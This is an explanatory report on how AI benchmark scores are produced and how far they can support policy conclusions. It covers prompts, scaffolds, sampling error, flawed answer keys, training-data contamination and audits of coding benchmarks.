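# Benchmark evidence on AI progress and the policy conclusions it can support

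## What a benchmark is and how its results reach policy

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that people use to compare AI systems and track how they change over time. The result is usually a single number, such as the percentage of exam questions answered correctly. Most benchmarks used in policy debates test language models, which are programs that developers train on very large amounts of text and that respond to written requests with text, computer code or commands to other software. The word "benchmark" comes from land surveying, where a bench mark was a horizontal groove that surveyors used to support a levelling rod when measuring elevations (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025).

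Benchmark scores reach governments by several routes. Developers publish them when they release a model. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on the political economy of AI measurement, calls the score "a governance instrument" because press releases, regulatory filings and public rankings use it to support claims about what AI can do. Scores also appear in official reports. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which has an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, charts the scores of leading systems on four benchmarks in programming, mathematics and science between April 2023 and November 2025. It also acknowledges that no widely accepted classification of AI abilities exists, which leaves policymakers with "a patchwork of benchmarks and sources".

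Public bodies have also started to set standards for the tests. Nine countries and the European Union belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose *Best Practice* (2026) advises outside evaluators on how to run them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its own draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), for comment. NIST counts procurement specialists and business decision-makers among the people who use benchmark results, and cautions that automated benchmarks cannot meet every aim of an evaluation. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, refer to benchmarks directly.

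### The parts of a benchmark

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) defines a benchmark as a combination of one or more datasets and a metric that represents one or more tasks or abilities and that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared way to compare methods. Under this definition, one researcher's set of questions becomes a benchmark only when others start to use it. Eriksson and colleagues later built on this definition.

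The dataset consists of items, each a single question or task. The grader determines whether an answer counts as correct, and may be an answer key, a program, a person or another model. The metric turns the grader's results into a number, usually the share of items the system got right. A system that has to do more than reply once also needs a scaffold (or "harness"), the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions during the test. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out in *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) that testing an "agent" means testing the model and its scaffold together.

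Interpreting a score also requires a comparison. The usual one is with a human baseline, the measured performance or working time of people on the same tasks. Without a human baseline, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, it is hard to say whether 10% is a strong result or a poor one. The other common comparison is with frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. Which models qualify changes quickly, and a frontier model from 2020 would be weak by today's standards.

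In an invented benchmark item, a school needs 150 pencils, and the shop sells them only in boxes of 12. The question is how many boxes the school must buy, and the options are (A) 12, (B) 12.5, (C) 13 and (D) 14. The answer key lists C, because 12 boxes contain only 144 pencils.

The tester's software first builds the prompt, the text that the model receives. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes a procedure that suits this kind of question. The prompt begins with a line naming the subject, followed by up to five solved examples, the new question and the word "Answer:". The model doesn't need to write an explanation. It assigns a probability to every piece of text that might come next, and the software reads the values for the four letters, say 0.21 for A, 0.09 for B, 0.64 for C and 0.06 for D. C has the highest value, so the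 software records it as the model's answer, and the grader awards one point because C matches the key. The model would have earned the same point with 0.40 on C and 0.39 on A, so the score doesn't show how close the two values were.

The software repeats this for every item. If the benchmark has 400 items and the model gets 300 of them right, its score is 75%. Blind guessing among four options would yield about 25%, so the informative part of the scale starts at about that score. A model that knew the answers to two thirds of the items and guessed at the rest would also score 75% on average.

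### Four kinds of test

The pencil question is multiple-choice. The best-known benchmark of this type is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Hendrycks and colleagues built. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Grading costs almost nothing because software only has to compare the model's chosen letter with the correct one.

Some benchmarks pose problems with checkable answers but give no options to choose from. *Benchmarks 101* (2025), Aspen Digital's primer for policymakers, gives the example of MATH, a collection of questions and answers from past high school mathematics competitions. The model has to produce the answer itself, and a program compares the final result with the answer key. Guessing rarely succeeds, but a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning and still be marked correct.

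Agent tasks are less like exam questions. An agent is a model that works in a loop, calling a tool such as a web browser or a program that runs code, reading the result, and deciding what to do next. SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic describes as a widely used test of this kind, takes its items from GitHub, a site where programmers store code and report faults. The agent receives a fault report from a popular software project and has to change the code to fix it. The grader then runs the project's own tests, and the change passes only if it fixes what was failing without breaking anything that worked before. This kind of grading checks the outcome and can ignore the agent's account of it. For example, if an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database.

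Some evaluations use votes on preferred answers instead of an answer key. On LMArena, a public website, a visitor types a request, receives answers from two models and votes for the better one. A rating method from chess turns the votes into a ranking, giving more credit for beating a highly rated opponent than a weak one. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 100 points corresponds to an expected win rate of about 64%. LMArena measures which answers people like. It fits the definition of a benchmark only loosely, because visitors constantly supply new requests.

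Which tests exist depends very much on what is easy to grade. Hendrycks and colleagues chose multiple choice because free text is notoriously hard to score and had no standard metric. According to the International Network, automating the grading pushes evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily and away from what they most want to know. Using a language model as the grader reduces this problem but does not remove it. In Anthropic's comparison, graders written as code are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they may reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. Model graders can handle free text, but their verdicts can vary between runs and need calibration against human judgement. Human experts provide the standard for both and are slow and expensive.

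### How exams gave way to agent tasks

Governments used benchmarks to buy computers well before benchmarks were used to track progress in AI. Raji and colleagues start their history in 1962, with a series of commercial reports that compared machines by their performance on prototype tasks, so buyers didn't have to weigh each vendor's features one by one. By 1976 the US government was using standard libraries of mock programs to choose computer systems.

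Researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted the idea in the 1980s, with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. They combined public training data, competitors working on the same task, and a referee who scored the entries. This let a field show steady improvement on a narrow, practical problem. Later benchmarks had broader ambitions. ImageNet (2009), a vast collection of labelled photographs, aimed to cover the whole world of objects, and GLUE (2018), a set of English-language tasks, was presented as a test of general language understanding.

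Top models surpassed the human baseline on GLUE within a year. Researchers responded in 2019 with a harder version, SuperGLUE, and after about another year models had essentially matched people on that too. Both benchmarks had become saturated, meaning that the best models scored so near the top that the benchmarks no longer separated them. Saturation does not mean that a model has mastered the ability a benchmark is named after. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that because models still fell well short of people in language understanding as a whole, GLUE and SuperGLUE must have been missing important parts of it.

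Students collected MMLU's questions by hand from free online sources, including practice material for graduate school entrance and US medical licensing exams. In the first results, GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, scored 43.9%, while its three smaller versions scored near the 25% expected from guessing. UnifiedQA, which was smaller than the largest GPT-3 and further trained on other question-and-answer datasets, scored 48.9%. These averages combine very different results across subjects. GPT-3, for example, scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry.

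People still quote two human scores for MMLU. Untrained workers recruited online scored 34.5%, which GPT-3 had already beaten when the test was released. The expert score, 89.8%, is an estimate, because no group of experts took the whole test. Hendrycks and colleagues used the accuracy of test-takers at the 95th percentile where they could find it (about 87% for the medical licensing exams) and made what they call an educated guess for the other subjects.

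The paper predicted that MMLU would probably prove "an enduring and informative goalpost". By mid-2024 the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all scored around 88%, and researchers were moving to harder tests. GPQA Diamond contains doctorate-level science questions, and FrontierMath contains advanced mathematics problems. Humanity's Last Exam consists of graduate-level questions, crowdsourced after complaints that existing tests were too easy and not varied enough. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that leading models already outscored PhD-level experts on GPQA Diamond.

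Meanwhile, the form of the tests changed. Anthropic writes that evaluating earlier language models mostly meant one prompt and one response, and that tests with many steps became common as the models improved. One Terminal-Bench task, for instance, is to build the core of the Linux operating system from its source code. For tasks like that, it is natural to ask how long a skilled person would need, a question that makes little sense for a multiple-choice exam.

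### Five steps from items to a decision

A minister might read that a new model scored 90% on an exam, the same score the exam's makers estimate for experts, and tell parliament, "AI now matches experts, so we must act." Getting from the exam score to the need for action takes five inferences, and each depends on an assumption the minister hasn't stated.

*Items to score.* The minister treats 90% as a fact about the model. This assumes that the answer key is sound, that the prompt and scaffold did not unfairly lower the score, and that a second run would produce roughly the same figure. Saying that the model "matches" experts also assumes that the experts' 90% comes from real experts who answered the same items under comparable conditions.

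*From scores to trend.* The word "now" implies that AI did not match experts earlier. Attributing the difference in scores to the models assumes that the test, the scaffold and the scoring stayed the same between the two dates. The urgency of "must act" also suggests a belief that scores will keep rising.

A minister who cites an AI system's exam score as evidence that it matches experts is making a claim about general ability. *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), a survey of how researchers build and use datasets, gives two grounds on which a task can serve as a benchmark. The task may closely resemble a real use, with similar data. Or success on it may depend on abilities that can be defined separately from the task and that carry over to other tasks, but someone has to show that this is so. The minister's claim needs the second ground. The degree to which a test measures the ability it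 is supposed to measure is called construct validity.

*Ability to real-world effect.* Suppose the model does have a specialist's knowledge of medicine. A doctor's knowledge reaches patients through examinations, records, colleagues and rules on liability. The minister assumes that the model's knowledge would also reach them and would change diagnoses, jobs or costs. If the worry is misuse, the assumption is that someone with bad intentions could do more harm with the model than without it. Aspen Digital's primer describes the gap as the difference between performance "in the lab" and "in the wild".

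*Effect to policy decision.* "Act" could mean a licensing law, safety tests before release, money for retraining, or subsidies to speed up adoption, and agreeing on the effect does not settle which to choose. The minister assumes that the effect is large enough to justify a response, that the chosen measure would alter it, and that acting this year is better than acting later. Bengio and colleagues call the timing problem an "evidence dilemma", because early action can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Weighing these two risks is a political judgement, which the minister has already made by saying "must".

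## How a benchmark score is produced and how much it varies

Two careful testers can get different scores from the same model on the same questions, because each has to choose many settings before running the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, went through these choices one by one in *Why benchmarking is hard* and measured how much some of them change the score.

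### Prompt and temperature

Epoch's main example is GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 doctorate-level science questions with four options each. It is about as simple as a benchmark gets, but the tester still has to write the instructions around each question, and Epoch found that four widely used software packages all do this differently. One ends the prompt with "Let's think step by step". Another instructs the model to finish with a line containing only the word "Answer" and a letter, so that a program can find the answer in a long reply. Only some packages also tell the model that it is a helpful assistant.

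The four packages also have different default temperatures (0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1). Temperature controls how often a model picks a less likely continuation of its text. At 0 the model always picks the most likely one, and at 1 it draws at random according to the probabilities it has assigned. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that even at 0, answers still vary for other reasons, such as how a provider's computers group requests into batches.

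Epoch ran OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures, and its average score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%. Epoch does not consider this difference statistically significant, because the benchmark's 198 questions are too few to establish it and scores varied by a similar amount between runs with the same set-up. Epoch also reports that developers' own GPQA Diamond scores match those of independent testers. The wording of the prompt therefore seems to matter little for current models on a simple exam, though Epoch says it used to matter more.

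### Scaffolds, budgets and attempts

Testers have far more choices to make on agent tasks, above all which scaffold to use. On SWE-bench Verified, which has agents repair faults in real software, Epoch found that switching the scaffold changed the score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 points. The score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, changed by up to 15 points.

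No scaffold is neutral between models. Running every model in the same plain scaffold makes the scores easier to compare, but some models will do worse than they would in a product built for them. Giving each model its own scaffold brings the test closer to the best that current products can do, but part of any difference between two models' scores then comes from the work of the engineers who built the scaffolds. Epoch also warns that tailoring a scaffold to each model can turn into tailoring it to the test.

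The list of items sometimes changes too. OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its o3 and o4-mini models, because of technical trouble with the test environments. If a model scores 70% on 477 problems, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from about 67% to 71%, depending on how many of the missing 23 it would have solved.

Testers also have to decide how much work a model may do before it must answer, usually measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports a hard limit of 1,000,000 tokens per problem for Epoch's test on FrontierMath, the set of advanced mathematics problems. At 660,000 tokens, the software forces the model to submit an answer. A model that needed 1.5 million tokens to solve a problem would score zero on it, the same as a model that made no progress.

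The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each item on any one attempt, and the tester gives it five independent attempts per item. The expected average over all attempts is 30%. Under a rule known as pass@5, an item counts as solved if at least one attempt succeeds, and the expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If at least three attempts must succeed, it is 16%. All three scores could come from the same set of answers. Pass@5 is reasonable when a person or program can check the attempts and keep a good one, as with code that has reliable tests. It is much less informative about tasks where only the first attempt counts.

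### The company that serves the model

Anyone with suitable computers can run an open model, so several companies often sell access to the same one. Epoch tested several open models through different providers on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark on which guessing would yield 25%. It averaged four runs each time, and every model's score varied by provider. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* gives approximate values from Epoch's chart for one of these models, GLM-4.6, which scored around 80% through two providers and below 40% through two others.

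Providers' technical faults, rather than a lack of physics knowledge, lowered GLM-4.6's scores. Some providers rejected requests because they were too busy, and others returned empty or incomplete replies. Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and then marked the item wrong. Epoch chose this rule to compare providers and says that it resolves such errors before publishing ordinary benchmark results. The 40-point gap therefore shows how far off an unchecked test can be, and is not the usual margin of error on a published score.

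Other faults are harder to notice. Many models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much reasoning text they generate before answering. One provider never received this setting for gpt-oss, and the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Epoch found that providers served newer models noticeably worse than established ones. This is a problem because people most want scores in the first days after a release.

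The programming interface can also affect a model's score. The developer MiniMax reports a gap of 23 points on tau-bench, a customer service test, between its own interface and the standard one. MiniMax has a reason to prefer its own interface, but OpenAI also reports a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is the clearest recent example of how much a scaffold can matter. Its items are simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls and the goal by trial, and then reach the goal. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline. Human testers could solve every game, but *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the average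 tester would score only 48% on the public games, because wasted moves lower the score.

OpenAI published that article in July, after its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. Its staff reviewed the game records and found two features of ARC Prize's scaffold that made it hard for the model to learn. The scaffold threw away the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest part.

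OpenAI then ran the public games with a scaffold that kept the model's reasoning and used compaction, which summarises old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on these games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about one sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but it fairly pointed out that its own products, ChatGPT and Codex, use both settings.

On 3 September 2026 ARC Prize published results on the benchmark's semi-private games for OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with both kinds of scaffold. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at six levels of reasoning effort. The costs below are rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

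| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard scaffold | Score, Provider Adapter scaffold | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

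The Standard scaffold is the same for all developers' models, and the model has to decide what to write in its visible notes. The Provider Adapter scaffold uses OpenAI's own features for keeping reasoning and compacting long conversations. Astra scored 96.7% on the Adapter scaffold with no reasoning effort, compared with 62.7% on the Standard scaffold at maximum effort, and every Adapter run cost less than every Standard run. On the Standard scaffold, scores varied by 45 points across reasoning effort settings but did not rise steadily with effort, as "none" scored twice as high as "low".

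ARC Prize treats the Standard result as the one to compare across developers, and argues that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. Much of the public discussion instead compared the 99.9% in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the 7.8% came from the Standard scaffold. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's own launch coverage made this comparison without mentioning the scaffolds. On the Standard scaffold, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain between two models but 37 points smaller than the popular comparison suggested.

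Both of Astra's scores are correct. The Adapter result is more useful for judging what customers can do with Astra, because it is closer to how OpenAI deploys its models. The Standard result is better for a chart comparing several developers, at least until rival models have their own adapters. ARC Prize now plans to publish both with clear labels.

This kind of confusion extends well beyond ARC-AGI-3. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay by the person who wrote OpenAI's critique of SWE-bench Verified, criticizes people for comparing headline numbers that testers often produced "under fundamentally different conditions".

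### Wrong answers in the answer key

On FrontierMath the grader was often wrong, whereas in the earlier examples only the set-up varied. Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the problems. A typical one takes a specialist several hours to solve, and the hardest can take days. Mistakes are therefore hard to find, because a reviewer has to redo much of that work.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a human review would follow. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the three easier tiers, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in Tier 4, the hardest. That left 338 of the original 350 problems, 43 of them in Tier 4.

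If the answer key is wrong on a problem, a model that solves it correctly is usually marked wrong. If the key is wrong on 10% of a benchmark's problems, even a perfect solver will score about 90%, and people may mistake that ceiling for a limit of the technology. These errors lower the scores of strong models most, since a weak model would have failed most of those problems anyway, so they can make the gap between strong and weak models look smaller than it is.

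According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a third-party digest of Epoch's posts, the correction raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models broadly similar. If so, the original scores were still a reasonable guide to which model was ahead, but people who used them to judge how much research mathematics AI could do underestimated it. Old and corrected scores also don't belong on the same trend line unless Epoch has rerun the old model, which it has done for a selection of notable models.

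### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only a sample of the questions its authors could have written, so a different sample of equal difficulty would have produced a slightly different score, even with a perfect answer key and a fixed set-up. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation.

Each item yields either 1 or 0. If the model's true success rate on questions of this kind is p, the variance of one result is p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, and the standard error is the square root of what remains:

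standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

For a score of 90% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 198) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. The range within about two standard errors of the score is 86% to 94%, and a range calculated this way should contain the true rate roughly 95% of the time. For a score of 50% on the 43 problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 43) = 0.076, or 7.6 points, and the range is about 35% to 65%. This second range is slightly wider in practice because Epoch normally excludes the two public problems from its scores.

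The same formula helps to judge which of Epoch's other findings could be due to chance. At 77% on GPQA Diamond, the standard error is 3 points, so chance could easily produce a spread from 74% to 80%. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, which gives a standard error of about 2 points at a score of 70%. Chance alone is unlikely to explain shifts of 11 and 15 points.

The formula fails for perfect scores. If a model solves all 43 problems, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies that the model's true success rate is exactly 100%. But a model with a true success rate of 95% would also solve all 43 about one time in nine.

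Running a benchmark several times removes only part of the uncertainty in a model's score, because it averages out the model's inconsistency on individual items but not the effect of which items were chosen. Suppose that a model always solves 60% of the items in a 200-item benchmark, never solves another 20%, and solves the remaining 20% half of the time. Its average score is 70%, with a standard error of 3.2 points for a single run. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond. In this example, 16 runs would reduce the standard error only to 2.9 points.

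*NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes a NIST publication on benchmark statistics that separates two quantities. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the fixed set of questions, which a tester can measure almost exactly with enough runs. "Generalized accuracy" is performance on the wider population of similar questions, and it always remains somewhat uncertain because the benchmark has a limited number of items. A claim that a model is good at science is about generalized accuracy, so this uncertainty applies to it. NIST used 22 frontier models and three benchmarks to test a statistical method for estimating uncertainty, and found it more precise than current techniques in many cases.

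Suppose model A answers 178 GPQA Diamond questions correctly (89.9%) and model B answers 170 (85.9%). Treating these as results from two separate exams gives a standard error of 3.3 points for the difference, so the 4-point lead looks like something chance could easily produce.

But both models answered the same questions, so only the questions that one got right and the other got wrong help show which is better. Perhaps A alone was right on 10 questions and B alone on 2. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. If A alone was instead right on 24 and B alone on 16, a split at least that uneven would occur about 27% of the time between equally good models. The total scores are the same in both cases, so someone who sees only the two percentages in a press release can't tell which case applies. The tester has to compare the models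 question by question, and outsiders can do so only if someone publishes the results for each question.

### Why weak elicitation gives a lower bound

GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% without any change to the model. The score rose because OpenAI got better at elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance on a test. The first score therefore understated the model's ability on these games by at least 25 percentage points.

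If a model really solves a problem, it can solve that problem with at least one set-up. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have misread the instructions, run out of tokens, lacked a tool or refused to answer. A better set-up could turn some of those failures into successes, so a score obtained with weak elicitation is a lower bound on what the model can do, and the model may be able to do much better.

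The argument holds only if the successes are genuine, which rules out lucky guesses and answers the model had already seen. The tester also must not have tuned the set-up on the same items that produce the score, because the best result from twenty prompts is partly luck. Sampling error lowers the bound further. For a model that scores 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a cautious lower bound is closer to 35%.

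The International Network calls that last mistake one of the most common and consequential in elicitation. It recommends dividing the items into three separate groups. The tester uses perhaps two to five items for first experiments and, as a starting point, 70–80% for tuning the prompt and settings. The remaining 20–30% stay unseen until the final run. Holding items back protects the score, but it leaves few for the final run when the benchmark is small. A quarter of Tier 4 would be about 11 problems, and a score of 50% on them would have a standard error of 15 points.

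Because a benchmark score is a lower bound on what a model can do, high scores are easier to use in safety decisions than low ones. A high score on a test of dangerous skills, if it is genuine, is direct evidence that the model has those skills. A low score is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to raise it. A developer who says that a model can't do something therefore has to report which scaffolds the testers used, how much compute they allowed, and whether they switched off the safeguards that make the model refuse requests. Even then, users may find a better scaffold after release.

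Stronger elicitation isn't always the right choice. A hospital that wants to know how a model will perform in its own software should test it there, with the settings its staff will use. A score from an expensive scaffold that the hospital will never buy would overstate that performance.

### What NIST asks testers to disclose

Readers can separate these effects only if testers report how they ran the benchmark, and many don't. Epoch AI notes that testers often omit even the prompt and the temperature, which makes it hard to explain why two scores differ.

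NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, is an attempt to change this. NIST released it on 30 January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The guidance is voluntary and covers three stages: choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It came from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The government has since renamed the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

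The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, goes through the draft practice by practice. By its account, NIST asks testers to do the following:

- document the settings of the test;
- report statistical uncertainty, both from the randomness of the model's answers and from the choice of items;
- consider publishing results for each item alongside the average;
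- release transcripts, the full records of what the model did, which NIST classes as an emerging practice;
- qualify the claims they make from the results.

The draft also cautions that the statistical analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format. A score can therefore have a small margin of error even though another scaffold would have moved it by 15 points. dcod.ch's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that NIST wants testers to document temperature and reasoning effort, and gives 500,000 weighted tokens, covering an agent's input and output, as an example of a token limit.

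The International Network's advice builds on NIST's draft and is more detailed in places. It tells testers to record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code, the number of trials and the rule for combining them. It also advises them to record the settings they tried and dropped, which would show how many attempts the reported score was chosen from. However, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), advises evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse or spoil the test.

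The Princeton researchers support most of NIST's draft and object mainly to how it handles repeated trials. NIST presents the number of trials as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, but the researchers would require repeated trials because agents with the same average score can fail in different ways. One agent with a 70% success rate may fail on the same 30% of tasks every time, so its operator can avoid giving it those tasks. Another may fail on different tasks in each run, so nobody knows in advance which ones to check. The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, with five runs per task. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily, while overall reliability improved only marginally. The researchers call these findings preliminary because they come from a limited set of benchmarks.

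## How scores come to overstate ability

Running a benchmark many times does not help if the model has already seen the questions. *The Benchmark Ceiling* separates two kinds of error with a simple equation:

score = true quality + systematic bias + random noise

Adding more items to a benchmark reduces random noise but not systematic bias. Contamination, tuning and cheating mostly push scores up, while a model that recognises a test may do better or worse than it would elsewhere.

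### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, and it can happen without any intent to cheat. Developers collect much of their training text from the public web, which contains published benchmarks, copies of their questions and discussions of the solutions. Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, call contamination "basically inevitable at this point" because the training data is too large to clean thoroughly. They add that building new benchmarks from old datasets increases the risk.

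Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems in some field and has memorised the answers to 20% of a benchmark's items. It gets all the memorised items right and 60% of the others, so it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%. A stronger model that can solve 90% of such problems, with the same share memorised, scores 92%. Contamination adds 8 points to the weaker model's score and 2 to the stronger one's, so the gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 24.

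*The Benchmark Ceiling* models how each benchmark item loses its power to separate the best systems. In the model, this power is greatest when the item's difficulty is close to the systems' ability, and it is multiplied by (1 − z), where z ranges from 0 for an item nobody has been exposed to to 1 for an item that has become fully predictable. The paper predicts that hard items will stay less contaminated than easy ones, because specialists write them in controlled settings and fewer copies circulate. That is plausible for FrontierMath, but not for a benchmark that takes all its items, hard and easy, from public websites.

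Developers can look for contamination by searching their training data for the text of the test. A search for exact matches misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders usually can't search the data. Outsiders can instead compare a model's scores on old items with its scores on items written after its training data ended. A sharp drop on the new items suggests memorisation, though the new items may simply be harder. Another approach is to check whether a model can supply details of an item that can't be inferred from the question.

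Benchmark authors can take several precautions to keep test questions out of training data. They can put their files behind a password, or include a canary string, a unique sequence of characters that lets developers find the files and exclude them from training. The string works only if developers filter for it and if people who copy the questions elsewhere also copy the string. Authors can also keep the questions private, as OpenAI did with GDPval. Experts in various fields wrote the tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI describes this approach as resource-intensive.

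Private items have drawbacks too. Outsiders can't check the answer key, and testing a model through its developer's interface means sending the questions to that developer. Existing models can't have memorised freshly written items, but those items may be in the next generation's training data. *The Benchmark Ceiling* recommends publishing the procedures while protecting the items and replacing them regularly. It also predicts that replacements will become more expensive, because fewer and fewer people can write questions that the best models find hard.

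### The audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro

The original SWE-bench (2023) took its problems from bugs that programmers had already fixed in 12 public software projects. Some of its tests rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, three to each, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) connects this work to the company's safety policy, in which the ability to complete software tasks unaided was a key part of one of the risk levels.

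By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) investigated whether the slowdown came from the models or the test. OpenAI selected the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and a second team rechecked every fault they reported.

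The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details the problem description never mentioned. One test required a new function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One problem described a single bug, but its tests checked for fixes to three. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

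The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were the ones most likely to be faulty. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could pass those 82, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best reported score was already 80.9%. Flaws in the test could therefore explain much of the slowdown.

However, models passed some problems that should have been nearly impossible. GPT-5.2 solved 31, worth about 6 percentage points on a 500-item test. For one problem, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes.

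OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different developers about every task, over as many as 15 turns. Another model judged how much task-specific information each reply contained, and OpenAI also checked for cases where GPT-5 had revealed too much. GPT-5.2 reproduced one original fix from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash recalled details of a task's description and fix from little more than the task's ID number.

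This is strong evidence that all three models had seen some of the material. It doesn't show how many points they gained from it, because OpenAI published examples but didn't estimate the inflation. OpenAI did find that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen. It concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software work. That is reasonable for the last few points below the ceiling, but the audit covered too little to show the same of earlier gains.

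OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder set from the company Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, also announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track SWE-bench Pro on its public dashboard because the new benchmark gave a clearer signal.

Frontier models' scores on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were classed as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review with five engineers per task found 249 (34.1%). The engineers looked only at flagged tasks, so they could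 not catch faults that the filter had missed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

A model can score 80.3% on a benchmark that is 30% broken because faults can raise scores as well as lower them. Some tests reject correct work, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The engineers considered excessive leniency the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. A model may also correctly guess or remember a requirement that the task doesn't state.

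The score, which corresponds to about 587 passes, still limits how those passes could be divided between sound and broken tasks. If 219 tasks are broken and the other 512 are sound, the model must have passed at least 75 broken tasks, even if it solved every sound one. If it passed all 219 broken tasks, it solved only 368 of the sound ones. Its pass rate on sound tasks was therefore between 72% and 100%.

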